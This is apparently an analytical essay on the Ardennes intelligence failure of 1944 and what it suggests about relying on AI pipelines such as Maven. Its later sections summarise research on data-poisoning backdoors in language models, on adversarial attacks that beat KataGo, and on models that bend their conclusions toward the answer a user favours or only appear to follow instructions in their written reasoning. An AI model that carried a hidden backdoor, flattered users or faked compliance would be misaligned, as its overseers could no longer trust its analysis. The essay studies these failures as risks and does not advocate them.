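The best evidence on whether the staffs relied on the lack of warning from Ultra would be the weekly summaries that Bradley's headquarters sent to the armies. Officers cleared for Ultra wrote them for other cleared officers, so they could state openly what Ultra did and did not contain, which they could not do in ordinary intelligence reports. Bradley's complaint would be largely proved if the officers cited the lack of decrypts as a reason for calm in early December, and hard to sustain if they warned that Bletchley was reading less. The armies were supposed to destroy their copies, so historians would have to look for the texts in the records of the units that transmitted them.

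A survey that Bradley's staff carried out after the German surrender cannot show how much the Allies trusted Ultra. Army headquarters ranked prisoners, tactical reconnaissance and photographs above signals intelligence as steady sources, but Howe points out that the questionnaire could not cover Ultra because most respondents did not know it existed.

Investigators disagree about whether the decrypts distinguished an offensive from a counter-attack. Howe says that later reviews of Ultra "exonerated the interpreters", even though the reviewers knew what had happened and could ignore irrelevant messages. He thinks the evidence pointed more clearly to the time than to the place, and that the Germans' new cover names prevented a firm interpretation. The inquiry that Beevor quotes gives more weight to the warning from Luftwaffe messages. Howe also says nothing in Ultra suggested close air support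 for a ground offensive, which is hard to reconcile with the 31 October order that fighters be convertible to fighter-bombers.

The British report of 28 December 1944 in the National Archives might explain part of the disagreement. Historians also need all of Army Group B's reconnaissance requests from that autumn to check whether those for the Meuse between Liège and Givet stood out.

A blind test would help more. A researcher could change the names in the complete run of signals from October to mid-December, including the thousands unrelated to the Ardennes, and do the same for a period when the Germans gathered an armoured reserve but used it only for defence. Analysts who did not know the outcomes would then try to identify which set came before an offensive. If they did no better than guessing, Bennett's criticism of the commands would be too harsh. Few military historians could take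 part, because they might recognise the Ardennes even with the names changed.

Drafts of the 12 December summary would help to show how strongly Bradley's staff believed that Germany was finished. If Sibert's text was already confident before Ingersoll made it livelier, the confidence did not come from Ingersoll's rewriting. The staff's working figures for German tanks, fuel and replacements would be even more useful. If the figures had fallen since November, historians could ask what evidence led the staff to lower them. If they had not, the staff had changed its conclusion without changing its estimate of German strength, and Bradley's need to show results from his offensive would look like a more important influence.

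Patton provides the best test of whether a good warning would have led a commander to move troops. He trusted his G-2, the warning identified the right sector, and he thought First Army was making a mistake there. On 12 December he told his staff to prepare specific plans for a German breakthrough into VIII Corps, but he kept his own offensive set for 19 December. When Bradley took an armoured division from him on the evening of the 16th, Patton ordered another into heavy fighting so that Bradley could not take it too. He later wrote that this showed "how little I appreciated the seriousness of the enemy attack".

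Koch, who had reason to blame others for the surprise, concluded that the failure was in evaluating and applying the intelligence, not in collecting it. Patton's conduct suggests that even a sound evaluation had limited effect when it gave no date and underestimated the scale of the attack. But Patton was not responsible for VIII Corps, so his conduct is weaker evidence of what Bradley or Hodges would have done with the same briefing.

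Bradley told Strong that he had earmarked divisions to move into the Ardennes. If he had, his headquarters or SHAEF may have kept a record from before 16 December showing that he had prepared for the risk, such as a list of units, a choice of roads or a warning to a division commander. If there is no such record, his preparations went no further than a conversation, whereas Patton's staff had plans ready for an attack on another army's front.

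## Does the comparison with AI systems hold?

In the autumn of 1944 Bletchley sent the western commands 40 to 50 signals a day about their front, few enough for one officer to read them all. A modern headquarters collects far more than its staff can look at, so it may rely on an AI pipeline, a chain of software and models that gathers, sorts and summarises information for a decision-maker. The Ardennes is a useful warning about such systems only if they and their users are likely to fail in a similar way.

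### An AI pipeline in military use

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented American example. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the software company Palantir now builds the system. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, more than 20,000 people used it in May 2025, and the number has probably since risen to about 80,000. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command, which directs American operations in its area of responsibility, uses it to analyse intelligence and operations. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

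CSIS describes roughly these steps:

1. Maven collects drone video, radar and satellite images, signals intelligence and documents. In 2024 CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, had connected it to 179 data sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen.
3. Human analysts confirm or reject the labels.
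4. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, answer analysts' questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.
5. Staff officers compare the available aircraft and weapons, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

The published results mostly concern speed. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people performed as well as one that used more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. These figures do not measure how many targets Maven overlooked or labelled wrongly, and CSIS relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir. Commanders in 1944 could check Ultra against prisoners' accounts and events in battle, but the public has no comparable record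 for Maven.

Maven was also built mainly to find targets, whereas the staffs of 1944 needed warning of an attack. But a staff looking for a build-up would use much the same images. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the US agency for satellite imagery, has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, which the staffs misjudged in the case of Sixth Panzer Army.

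### The argument from Ultra to AI

The argument that AI users could repeat the mistake of 1944 has four premises:

1. People come to trust a system that has been right for a long time.
2. People who trust a system check it less and give other evidence less weight.
3. The system earned its record under past conditions, so the record is a poor guide once an adversary has changed them.
4. When the system fails under the new conditions, it raises no alert, and its users cannot tell the failure from a quiet day.

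If all of these are true, a commander may be most exposed to surprise when the system's record is at its best. The evidence on AI is uneven. Researchers have measured how people respond to reliable machines and found ways to defeat some very strong ones, but they have hardly studied what soldiers do when a system raises no alert.

### How people respond to a good record

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, without enough checking. Psychologists were studying it long before language models existed. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises work from 1997 and 2010 which found that operators of highly reliable machines check less as failures become rarer. A 2016 review of experiments by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly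 more errors of this kind with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, who had taken the same test in 2022. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge, from the wings and tail, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

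On the easier images, participants could have checked the advice themselves, but the cadets still switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These rates are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The gap remained when they allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so military training may have helped, but the three years between the two surveys might also matter.

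The members of the public came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most, so knowledge does not steadily reduce the bias.

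The cadets also responded to the adviser's reputation, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Kahn and colleagues consider it well judged to trust an extensively tested adviser more, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Officers in 1944 had better grounds for trusting Ultra, because they had seen it prove right.

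People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals almost equal the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, about 1,580 for the public and 520 for the cadets. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include trials in which participants were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

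Distrust of a system has been deadly at least once. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Montgomery's headquarters had similarly discounted Ultra before Arnhem. People may trust a good system most readily when it confirms what they already plan to do.

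### When checking less is reasonable

Checking a machine less is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, one staff has an older machine and catches half of what it misses, while another has a better machine and checks nothing. Now suppose an enemy learns to hide half of its activity from either machine.

| | Machine misses | Staff catch | Staff and machine together miss |
|---|---|---|---|
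| Older machine, ordinary conditions | 10% | Half of these | 5% |
| Better machine, ordinary conditions | 2% | None | 2% |
| Older machine, enemy hides from it | 50% | Half of these | 25% |
| Better machine, enemy hides from it | 50% | None | 50% |

The trusting staff do better under ordinary conditions but twice as badly once the enemy has adapted. Over many cases they still miss less in total, unless the enemy hides successfully in more than about one case in nine. But the cases are not equally important, since missing one offensive of thirty divisions could be a disaster, while a staff could overlook many trucks without much harm. An enemy is also likely to save his best concealment for the operation that matters most to him.

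*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that the most dangerous failures in safety-critical work occur when people defer to a machine's wrong output, because the machine and its users then make the same error. If the machine only advises or audits, it argues, the machine's errors and theirs are largely independent, and the combination is safer even when the machine is imperfect. The paper does not test this experimentally, but the argument fits the advantage that Koch may have gained at Third Army by keeping his order-of-battle officer away from Ultra.

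Analysts using a pipeline like Maven, however, cannot independently check everything. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Images that the software does not flag may therefore go unseen. Bradley's staff could have chosen to give their other sources more weight, but analysts using Maven depend on the software to choose what they look at.

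Software can also replace the people who would have noticed its mistakes. *October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) reports remarks made in July 2026 by Major General Roni Numa, who heads the Israeli army's investigation into its handling of a Hamas invasion plan. Numa criticised the army's reliance on technology and said that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. He did not say how many of those listeners the units had replaced. But automation can also give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such systems staffs spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

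### When there is no alert

Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Bradley accused his staff of an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not test for errors of omission, because only participants who received advice could change their answers. It provides good evidence that some future officers resist bad advice, but no evidence about how they behave when there is no advice.

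Medical research on missed omissions offers a closer comparison. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of gaps in AI-written clinical notes, collects several earlier results. In one experiment with planted errors, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4 per cent. The two experiments used different reviewers and different material, so the source document may not explain the better result.

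Having a second model check the first is not an obvious remedy. In the same study, language models acting as judges caught 24.6 to 36.9 per cent of omissions in their best configurations, about the same share as the physicians caught, though on a different task.

The physicians found wrong statements no more often than missing ones, which weakens the comparison with 1944. Missing an omission may still do more harm, because a staff that accepts a false report of tanks may discover the mistake when it sends a patrol, while a staff that never hears about real tanks has no reason to send one.

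Pipelines may also omit things that a model would have reported in answer to a different question. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. It predicts that clinicians who trust such a model will not find the missing item themselves. In military use, an analyst who asked a pipeline only about armour heading for the Roer might get an accurate answer that left out bridging equipment at Bitburg. First Army's staff did learn about the bridging engineers but gave the report too little weight. An officer who saw only that answer would not have known about them.

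### Opponents who look for weaknesses

The board game Go offers the clearest example of a system with a strong record failing against a new kind of opponent. The program KataGo, which learned largely by playing against itself, plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games against it. The attacking programs did not play Go well, but won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders.

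The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also trained KataGo to defend against the attack, but the underlying weakness remained. The experiment supports the premise about changed conditions, because KataGo's results against ordinary opponents had not revealed the weakness.

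The attack on KataGo is a less exact match for radio silence, because KataGo could see the whole board and lost by misjudging positions. The better parallel is with the Allied staffs who saw trains loaded with tanks near Euskirchen and assumed that the tanks were going to the Roer. KataGo's failures were also easier to discover, since they showed up as lost games. Researchers could attack it thousands of times, while the Germans had one chance to surprise the Allies in the Ardennes and could not rehearse against Eisenhower's staff. But the attack also worked on Go programs it had not trained against, so a modern adversary might be able to practise on a similar system without access to the actual one.

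An attacker can also tamper with a language model before anyone uses it by slipping malicious documents into its training text, which is called data poisoning. These documents can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the text, which would become very difficult as training sets grew.

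Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a model stayed nearly constant, so the poisoned share of the text could be about 43 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

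A backdoored model could pass ordinary tests and build an excellent record, because testers would be unlikely to use the trigger by chance. Still, the largest model in these experiments was much smaller than today's leading ones, and the attacker has to get his documents into the training text. The experiments do not show that anyone has done this to a military system. Ultra faced no such attack, and the closest equivalent in 1944 was the cover story in German movement orders.

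### Adversaries who know they are watched

The Germans apparently did not know about Ultra, so the Ardennes is a weaker precedent for deliberate attacks on AI, in which an adversary studies a trusted system and exploits its blind spots. It does show that an adversary can blind a source without knowing that it exists. Maven's adversaries have a much easier task than the Germans did, because the Pentagon and Palantir have publicly described the system and released videos of it.

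Hamas knew that Israel was watching when it planned its attack of 7 October 2023, in which its fighters killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. It had uncovered an Israeli intelligence operation in Gaza in 2018. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) summarises an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, which found that Israel had a poor network of spies there afterwards. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports the army's finding that Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while it prepared, and revived border protests in the last month as a deception. Hamas then kept quiet for 24 hours, which intelligence officers did not find suspicious. In Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, a duty officer recalls having nothing to write in his daily report. Israel's signals-intelligence unit had a policy of following senior Hamas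 leaders but not lower-ranking men, so it missed hundreds of their phones and radios the night before the attack. Yet Israel also had more explicit evidence than Ultra provided about the Ardennes. It had obtained versions of the Hamas battle plan in 2018 and 2022. In the last two days it noticed 45 SIM cards gradually becoming active, but agents dismissed this because a similar number had become active a year earlier. Officers also chose not to warn the troops on the border, partly to protect their sources, much as the Allies limited their use of Ultra.

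The Israeli case therefore supports the claim that an adversary can stage calm for an audience he knows is listening, but it does not show that technical collection alone caused the failure. A committee under Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, as Lappin (2025) reports in *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*. The inquiries themselves are of mixed quality. According to Ynetnews, the committee judged two-thirds of the 25 it reviewed incomplete or insufficient, and five of those unfit to learn from. The army and the Shin Bet were also investigating themselves. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, as Helm (2026) notes in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

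### Decrypts and a model's inferences

A decrypt contained words that a German had written, and Hut 3 marked its own guesses. A computer-vision label is an estimate, because the model infers from a pattern of pixels that an object is a tank. A language model's output about an adversary's intentions involves even more inference, and an officer who gave it the weight of a decrypt would be mistaking that inference for the enemy's own words.

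This difference weakens the comparison in one respect. Commanders trusted Ultra partly because its contents were authentic, and users of an AI pipeline have no such reason to trust it. Users may also expect mistakes, as the cadets did. More cadets doubted than believed that AI is more accurate than people. Such caution might keep users from trusting AI as much as commanders trusted Ultra. However, Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors often look plausible, which makes them harder to notice than an obvious breakdown.

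A pipeline can also miss enemy activity at more stages than Ultra could. Suppose its sensors record 80 per cent of an enemy's movements, the vision model recognises 90 per cent of what they record, and the summary includes 90 per cent of what the model recognises. The commander then hears about only 65 per cent of the movements. Engineers who tested the vision model on recorded images would correctly report 90 per cent, and a commander might assume that figure applies to the whole pipeline. An enemy could lower the percentage at any stage with decoys or camouflage nets.

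AI has an advantage here, because staff can go back to the recorded images. A German message that no listening station heard was lost for good, but an analyst who doubts an AI summary can check the original video or run a different model over it. The analyst first needs a reason to doubt the summary, though, and has to choose which of the many hours of video to watch.

### Many sources in one system

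The best argument against the comparison is probably that an AI pipeline draws on many kinds of sources. Ultra depended on one kind, radio messages in certain ciphers, and the Germans could cut it off by keeping radio silence. An enemy who stops using his radios today may still appear on drone video, satellite images and radar. Since radar works at night and through cloud, he cannot rely on darkness and bad weather to hide him as the Germans did in the Eifel.

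The Allied staffs also had many sources in 1944, but they interpreted much of the evidence to fit what they already believed. An AI pipeline could have the same problem if one model interprets all the data. If three sensors each independently miss an armoured column one time in five, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred. But if the same model labels all their images, and one time in ten fails to recognise the column in any of them, the chance of missing it rises to nearly 11 per cent. Adding more sensors would hardly help, because the model would make the same mistake with their images.

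Maven's language models have come from a single company, Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, complained in 2026 that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised not to let it happen again. He was worried about how hard it is to replace a supplier, but a second model would also let analysts compare two interpretations of the same evidence. The models could still share a weakness, as the Go programs did.

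Before Maven, analysts had to consult several separate systems, sometimes on printouts from terminals in different places. The Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. The old method was slow, but analysts could see when two systems gave conflicting information, as Koch could when he compared Ultra with his other sources. A single map that combines every source can hide such conflicts unless its designers make it show them.

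## Would AI-assisted analysis have caught the attack?

Before signs of the German build-up could change anything in the Ardennes, the Allies had to collect them, process them into reports, estimate what the Germans would do, and decide whether to move troops. Suppose Bradley's headquarters had today's language models in the autumn of 1944, and clerks had typed every report for the models to read.

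### Collection

AI models could not have read messages that Bletchley never received. The Germans sent the orders for the attack by courier and much of the rest by landline. Modern computers would break Enigma far faster than Bletchley's machines did, but that is codebreaking rather than analysis, and many of the decrypted orders would have repeated the cover story.

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) raises missing data as the first practical obstacle to ending surprise with AI. He is a former head of US counterintelligence, and he gives the example of Cuba in 1962, when the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about the risk. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had placed no offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything like that. Brenner thinks a system trained only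 on past events would tend to make the same error.

Software could have helped with part of that mistake. A program could easily have counted the days since the last flight, and one that compared where the Allies had looked with where a German army could hide would have ranked the Eifel high among the places to check. Someone would still have had to fly there in November weather or send patrols through the woods.

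### Processing

An AI system could have helped most at this stage. Once the Ultra officers at 12th Army Group had burned a signal, they had only their index to consult. A language model could have collated every unit's reports each night, while the results were still useful, as Pogue's assistant did after the war. It could have listed the German requests for photographs of the Meuse crossings alongside the bridging engineers at Bitburg and the prisoners' talk of an attack before Christmas.

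Officers lower down stopped many reports before they got that far. A system that took in every company's log directly would have avoided this, though Captain Soya gave his warning aloud, and a model could have used it only if someone had written it down. The same system would have taken in the rumours and mistakes that battalions and regiments normally filter out.

In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) show how hard it is to pick out the important items afterwards. They analysed about 45,500 US State Department cables on Afghanistan and Iran from 1973 to 1979, when the Soviet invasion and the Iranian revolution surprised Washington. A model represented each cable's meaning as a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar contents had similar numbers. The researchers then looked for cables that differed sharply from others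 of the same three months.

If unusual messages precede surprises, unusual cables should have become more common as the two crises approached. Instead, they were slightly more common in the first half of the period, when little happened. One from 1978 reported that Khomeini was obtaining arms from Libya, which looks like a warning now, but others from 1973 and 1976 described student protests and labour unrest that came to nothing. Another that stood out strongly was about dried apricots. The overall content of the cables shifted somewhat more often towards 1979, but the shifts were not exceptionally large.

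Kern and colleagues used deliberately simple methods on a single source, and a modern language model could classify apricots as irrelevant. But their trade-off applies to any filter, because a staff that sets it to catch more warnings must also read more false ones.

Models also misread text. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 reports about hackers. Their answers were inconsistent, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Newer models probably do better, but inconsistency would be especially harmful in order-of-battle work, where analysts infer movement from changes in a unit's reported position. If a model read the same report differently on two days, placing a division near Cologne on Monday and in the Eifel on Tuesday, analysts could wrongly conclude that the division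 had moved.

A fall in radio traffic is easier to detect. A simple program could count the messages on each German network and raise an alert when the number dropped. A language model may be the wrong tool, since *Testing Time*, a University of Virginia assessment of 13 models on data that change over time, found that many struggled with the order of events. Bletchley's traffic analysts had already noticed the silences, so an alert would have added little unless it reached the staffs.

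Secrecy would have limited what any system could combine. A model that used decrypts to write a summary for an uncleared corps staff might have revealed the source by including a detail no prisoner could have known. Ultra representatives guarded against such leaks by hand. The Allies would probably have kept two systems, one for cleared officers and one for everyone else. Brenner lists classification barriers among the obstacles for American agencies today.

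### Estimate

If the system had held most of the evidence, it could have kept a list of rival explanations, such as a counter-attack on the Roer or an offensive farther south, and given each a probability every morning. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues for such continuous analysis because analysts' judgements go unrecorded between periodic reports. On 21 November, Sibert's staff had expressed worry about an offensive. A daily record would have shown when they stopped worrying, and somebody would have had to explain which evidence had lowered the probability.

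Scoring such forecasts is less helpful than it sounds when the event is rare. In an invented example, two forecasters estimate each day from 1 October to 15 December the chance that the Germans will begin a major offensive within seven days. The calm forecaster always says 2 per cent. The worried one says 2 per cent until 9 November, then 30 per cent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

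| Forecaster | Score on forecasts up to 8 December | Score on forecasts up to 15 December |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.0004 | 0.089 |
| Worried | 0.038 | 0.080 |

Until the last week, the forecaster who predicted calm had by far the better record, so a commander who trusted the record would have listened to him. Forecasters' scores are a fair guide only when they cover enough fronts, over a long enough time, to include several attacks.

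Recent research gives some idea of how well models would have judged the evidence itself. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from research papers, accident investigations, financial analyses and similar documents. The models received the facts without the conclusions and had to suggest what might explain them. Another model then compared the answers in pairs. Three of the 15 models ranked above hypotheses drawn from the experts' own documents. In safety investigations, the closest of the six fields to intelligence work, only one did. Giving the models structured analytic methods, which analysts use to discipline their reasoning, helped only some of them.

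These results suggest that a good model would have put an offensive on the list. However, the facts in Zhong and colleagues' cases came from documents that experts wrote after finding the answer, so someone had already left out most irrelevant details.

The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a comparison of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts, using the official American standards for intelligence writing. The models did best on tasks such as considering alternatives and arguing clearly. They struggled to describe how good a source was, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions. The Allied staffs needed both sets of skills in December 1944, because Bradley's 12 December summary lacked a serious alternative and the staffs also needed to know how little Ultra could by then observe.

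Forecasting is the best-studied part of the problem. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, ForecastBench asks models for the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have memorised the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that did about as well on ForecastBench as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, but worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems matched superforecasters.

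Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute itself plans a new human round this autumn. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such analyses, notes that professional forecasters still outperformed individual AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. None of these contests closely resembles the Ardennes, because most of their questions concern events that nobody is trying to hide from the forecaster.

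Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters and found that none reliably beat the price it had received, and 442 scored worse. In 1944 the closest equivalent to this price was the opinion of the other headquarters. A model that read Montgomery's estimate, which ruled out a major German offensive, might have moved its own forecast towards it, and its agreement would then have looked like independent support.

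Officers could also have steered an AI model without meaning to. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on invented data with a known correct answer. The models that were most accurate when given neutral requests were often the ones that changed their conclusions most readily when the request favored a particular answer. Bradley's staff wanted to show that the November offensive was wearing the Germans down, and if they had asked a model for evidence of attrition, it would have found plenty.

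The war that began in the Middle East in February 2026 allowed a more realistic trial. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models whose training had ended before the war, giving them only the news available to the public at each of 11 moments in its first days. Some predicted escalation before the fighting started. The models reasoned best about economics and supplies, and less consistently about political signals and the interaction of several governments. They first expected a short war, then a longer one as the news came in. The paper also cites a 2025 study which found that models usually change their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives.

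That pattern would have had both advantages and drawbacks in December 1944. A model good at analyzing supplies might have given more weight to the order for trucks from Italy. But the staffs' central mistake was about which German was making the decisions, the kind of ambiguous political question on which the models did worse. An AI system would probably have continued to treat an offensive as a serious possibility, but it is much less likely to have identified the Ardennes and the week.

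### Decision

Strong had already raised the Ardennes with Bradley, and no system working from the same evidence could honestly have given him the unequivocal sign he wanted. Brenner's example of a closed mind is the Israeli intelligence chief in 1973, who was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal despite ample evidence that it intended to.

Commanders might also give a machine's forecast too much weight. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. In December 1944, a confident, well-written forecast of a counter-attack on the Roer, with a precise probability, could have hurt the Allies as much as a warning about the Ardennes could have helped them.

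A 30 or 40 per cent probability of attack would have been most useful for precautions that took little effort, such as General Barton's recall of his men from the rest areas. Planning takes even less effort, and Brenner thinks AI can help work out how best to use limited forces against a possible attack. With such help, the divisions Bradley said he had earmarked could have had written orders and routes.

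### Why asking a model about 1944 proves nothing

A modern model given the intelligence estimates of early December 1944 would predict a German attack through the Ardennes, because its training data includes histories of the battle. Instructing it to ignore that knowledge does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on forecasting questions and found that models kept an advantage on events from before the end of their training, even when their written reasoning appeared to comply. The study recommends testing only on later events, which would rule out 1944.

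One way around this is to use a model that has never read about the war. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes training on historical text alone, and also tests Talkie, a model whose training text ends in 1930. Such models are much weaker. In *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests on how well models represent the past, a version of Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model from 1930 would also have to learn what a panzer division was before it could analyse the intelligence.

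Testers could instead disguise the events. *SocietyBench* (2026) did this for five recent events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. It replaced every name using a fixed table and shifted every date by the same amount. Restoring the real names and dates changed the models' calibration, which is how well their probabilities match what happens, by only one point on average. That is encouraging, but a model has seen far more about the Battle of the Bulge than about any of those events, and it might recognise a surprise winter attack through wooded hills towards a port even with the names changed.

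Disguising the Ardennes evidence could also make a model perform worse. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing names with numbered labels sharply lowered scores on a test that required models to combine information from several documents. Scores seemed to fall more for more capable models. A model that missed the attack in the disguised evidence might therefore have failed because of the labels.

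### A fair replay

The closest thing to such a test so far is a preliminary study for the fiftieth anniversary of the October 1973 war. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Yom Kippur War*, researchers gave ChatGPT disguised reports in stages. One set represented the weeks before Pearl Harbor, another the weeks before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and a third an imaginary crisis over a missile from Syria. They ran each scenario about ten times, with variations. On the eve of the 1973 war, the model did not forecast an attack the next day, but it judged that war was becoming more likely and recommended immediate defensive measures. It also lowered its estimate after receiving reassuring information, even if an expert in the scenario remained alarmed.

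The researchers thought the model performed like an analyst with several years' experience, but the article gives no scores. Both historical cases ended in a famous surprise attack, so a model that tended to predict attacks would have seemed perceptive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a related problem. Newspapers rarely report uneventful days, so test questions built from the news are mostly about things that happened, and a model can score better by predicting that events will occur.

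The blind test of human analysts that would help settle Bennett's quarrel with the commanders could be adapted for models. A tester would:

1. Gather everything a headquarters received over about ten weeks, in order of arrival rather than the date the Germans sent it.
2. Replace the names consistently, shift the dates, and redraw the map while keeping the distances, rivers and roads.
3. Prepare other sequences in the same way, including several in which no attack came.
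4. Feed in one day's reports at a time and ask for the chance of an attack in each sector within a week.
5. Give the same material to human analysts and to a simple rule, such as always answering with the average frequency of attacks.
6. Ask the model at the end which event it thinks it has been reading about.

Suitable quiet cases include the US Seventh Army's open flank in August 1944 and the Colmar pocket early in 1945. Colmar is especially useful because the trusted source was correct in that case and the others were wrong.

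Running each sequence again without the decrypts would show how much the model's estimate depended on them. If the estimated likelihood of an Ardennes attack rose without Ultra, the model had been treating the lack of a warning as evidence that no attack was coming.

A model might recognise a battle even if the last step doesn't reveal it. Testers could compare its results on famous and obscure cases, since a large gap would suggest that it was relying on memory. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) makes a similar comparison with modern questions. It compares a model's errors on events from before and after the end of its training, adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, and estimates how much memory raised the score.

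The test would need more than a handful of cases. Suppose each trial pairs a sequence that ended in an attack with one that did not, and the model must identify which ended in an attack. With three pairs, a model guessing at random would get them all right one time in eight. With ten pairs, it would get at least nine right about one time in a hundred. Ten pairs would require historians to find and transcribe the complete files for twenty episodes, which may be why nobody has reported such a test on the Ardennes.

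### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest safeguard that does not depend on the quality of the AI model is to report gaps in coverage alongside the intelligence itself, as Bletchley's traffic analysts recommended in 1945. A weekly Ultra summary in late November could have opened with how seldom Bletchley had broken the main army key in the west that month and which networks had fallen silent. That would have given officers a reason to treat the lack of a warning as weak evidence that no attack was coming.

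Evidence from language models supports marking gaps explicitly. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models documents with passages removed and asked what was missing. They did badly, and worse when less had been removed, but they improved substantially when a marker replaced the missing text. In an AI pipeline, the markers should come from logs of what each sensor recorded, not from a model's own description, because models describe sources poorly.

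If the enemy captures a coverage report, he learns which of his ciphers are safe. Gaps also lasted all autumn, and officers who read the same caution every week might have stopped noticing it. Finally, a coverage report can count only known gaps. Bletchley knew how many intercepted messages it had failed to read, but not how many messages the Germans had sent by courier.

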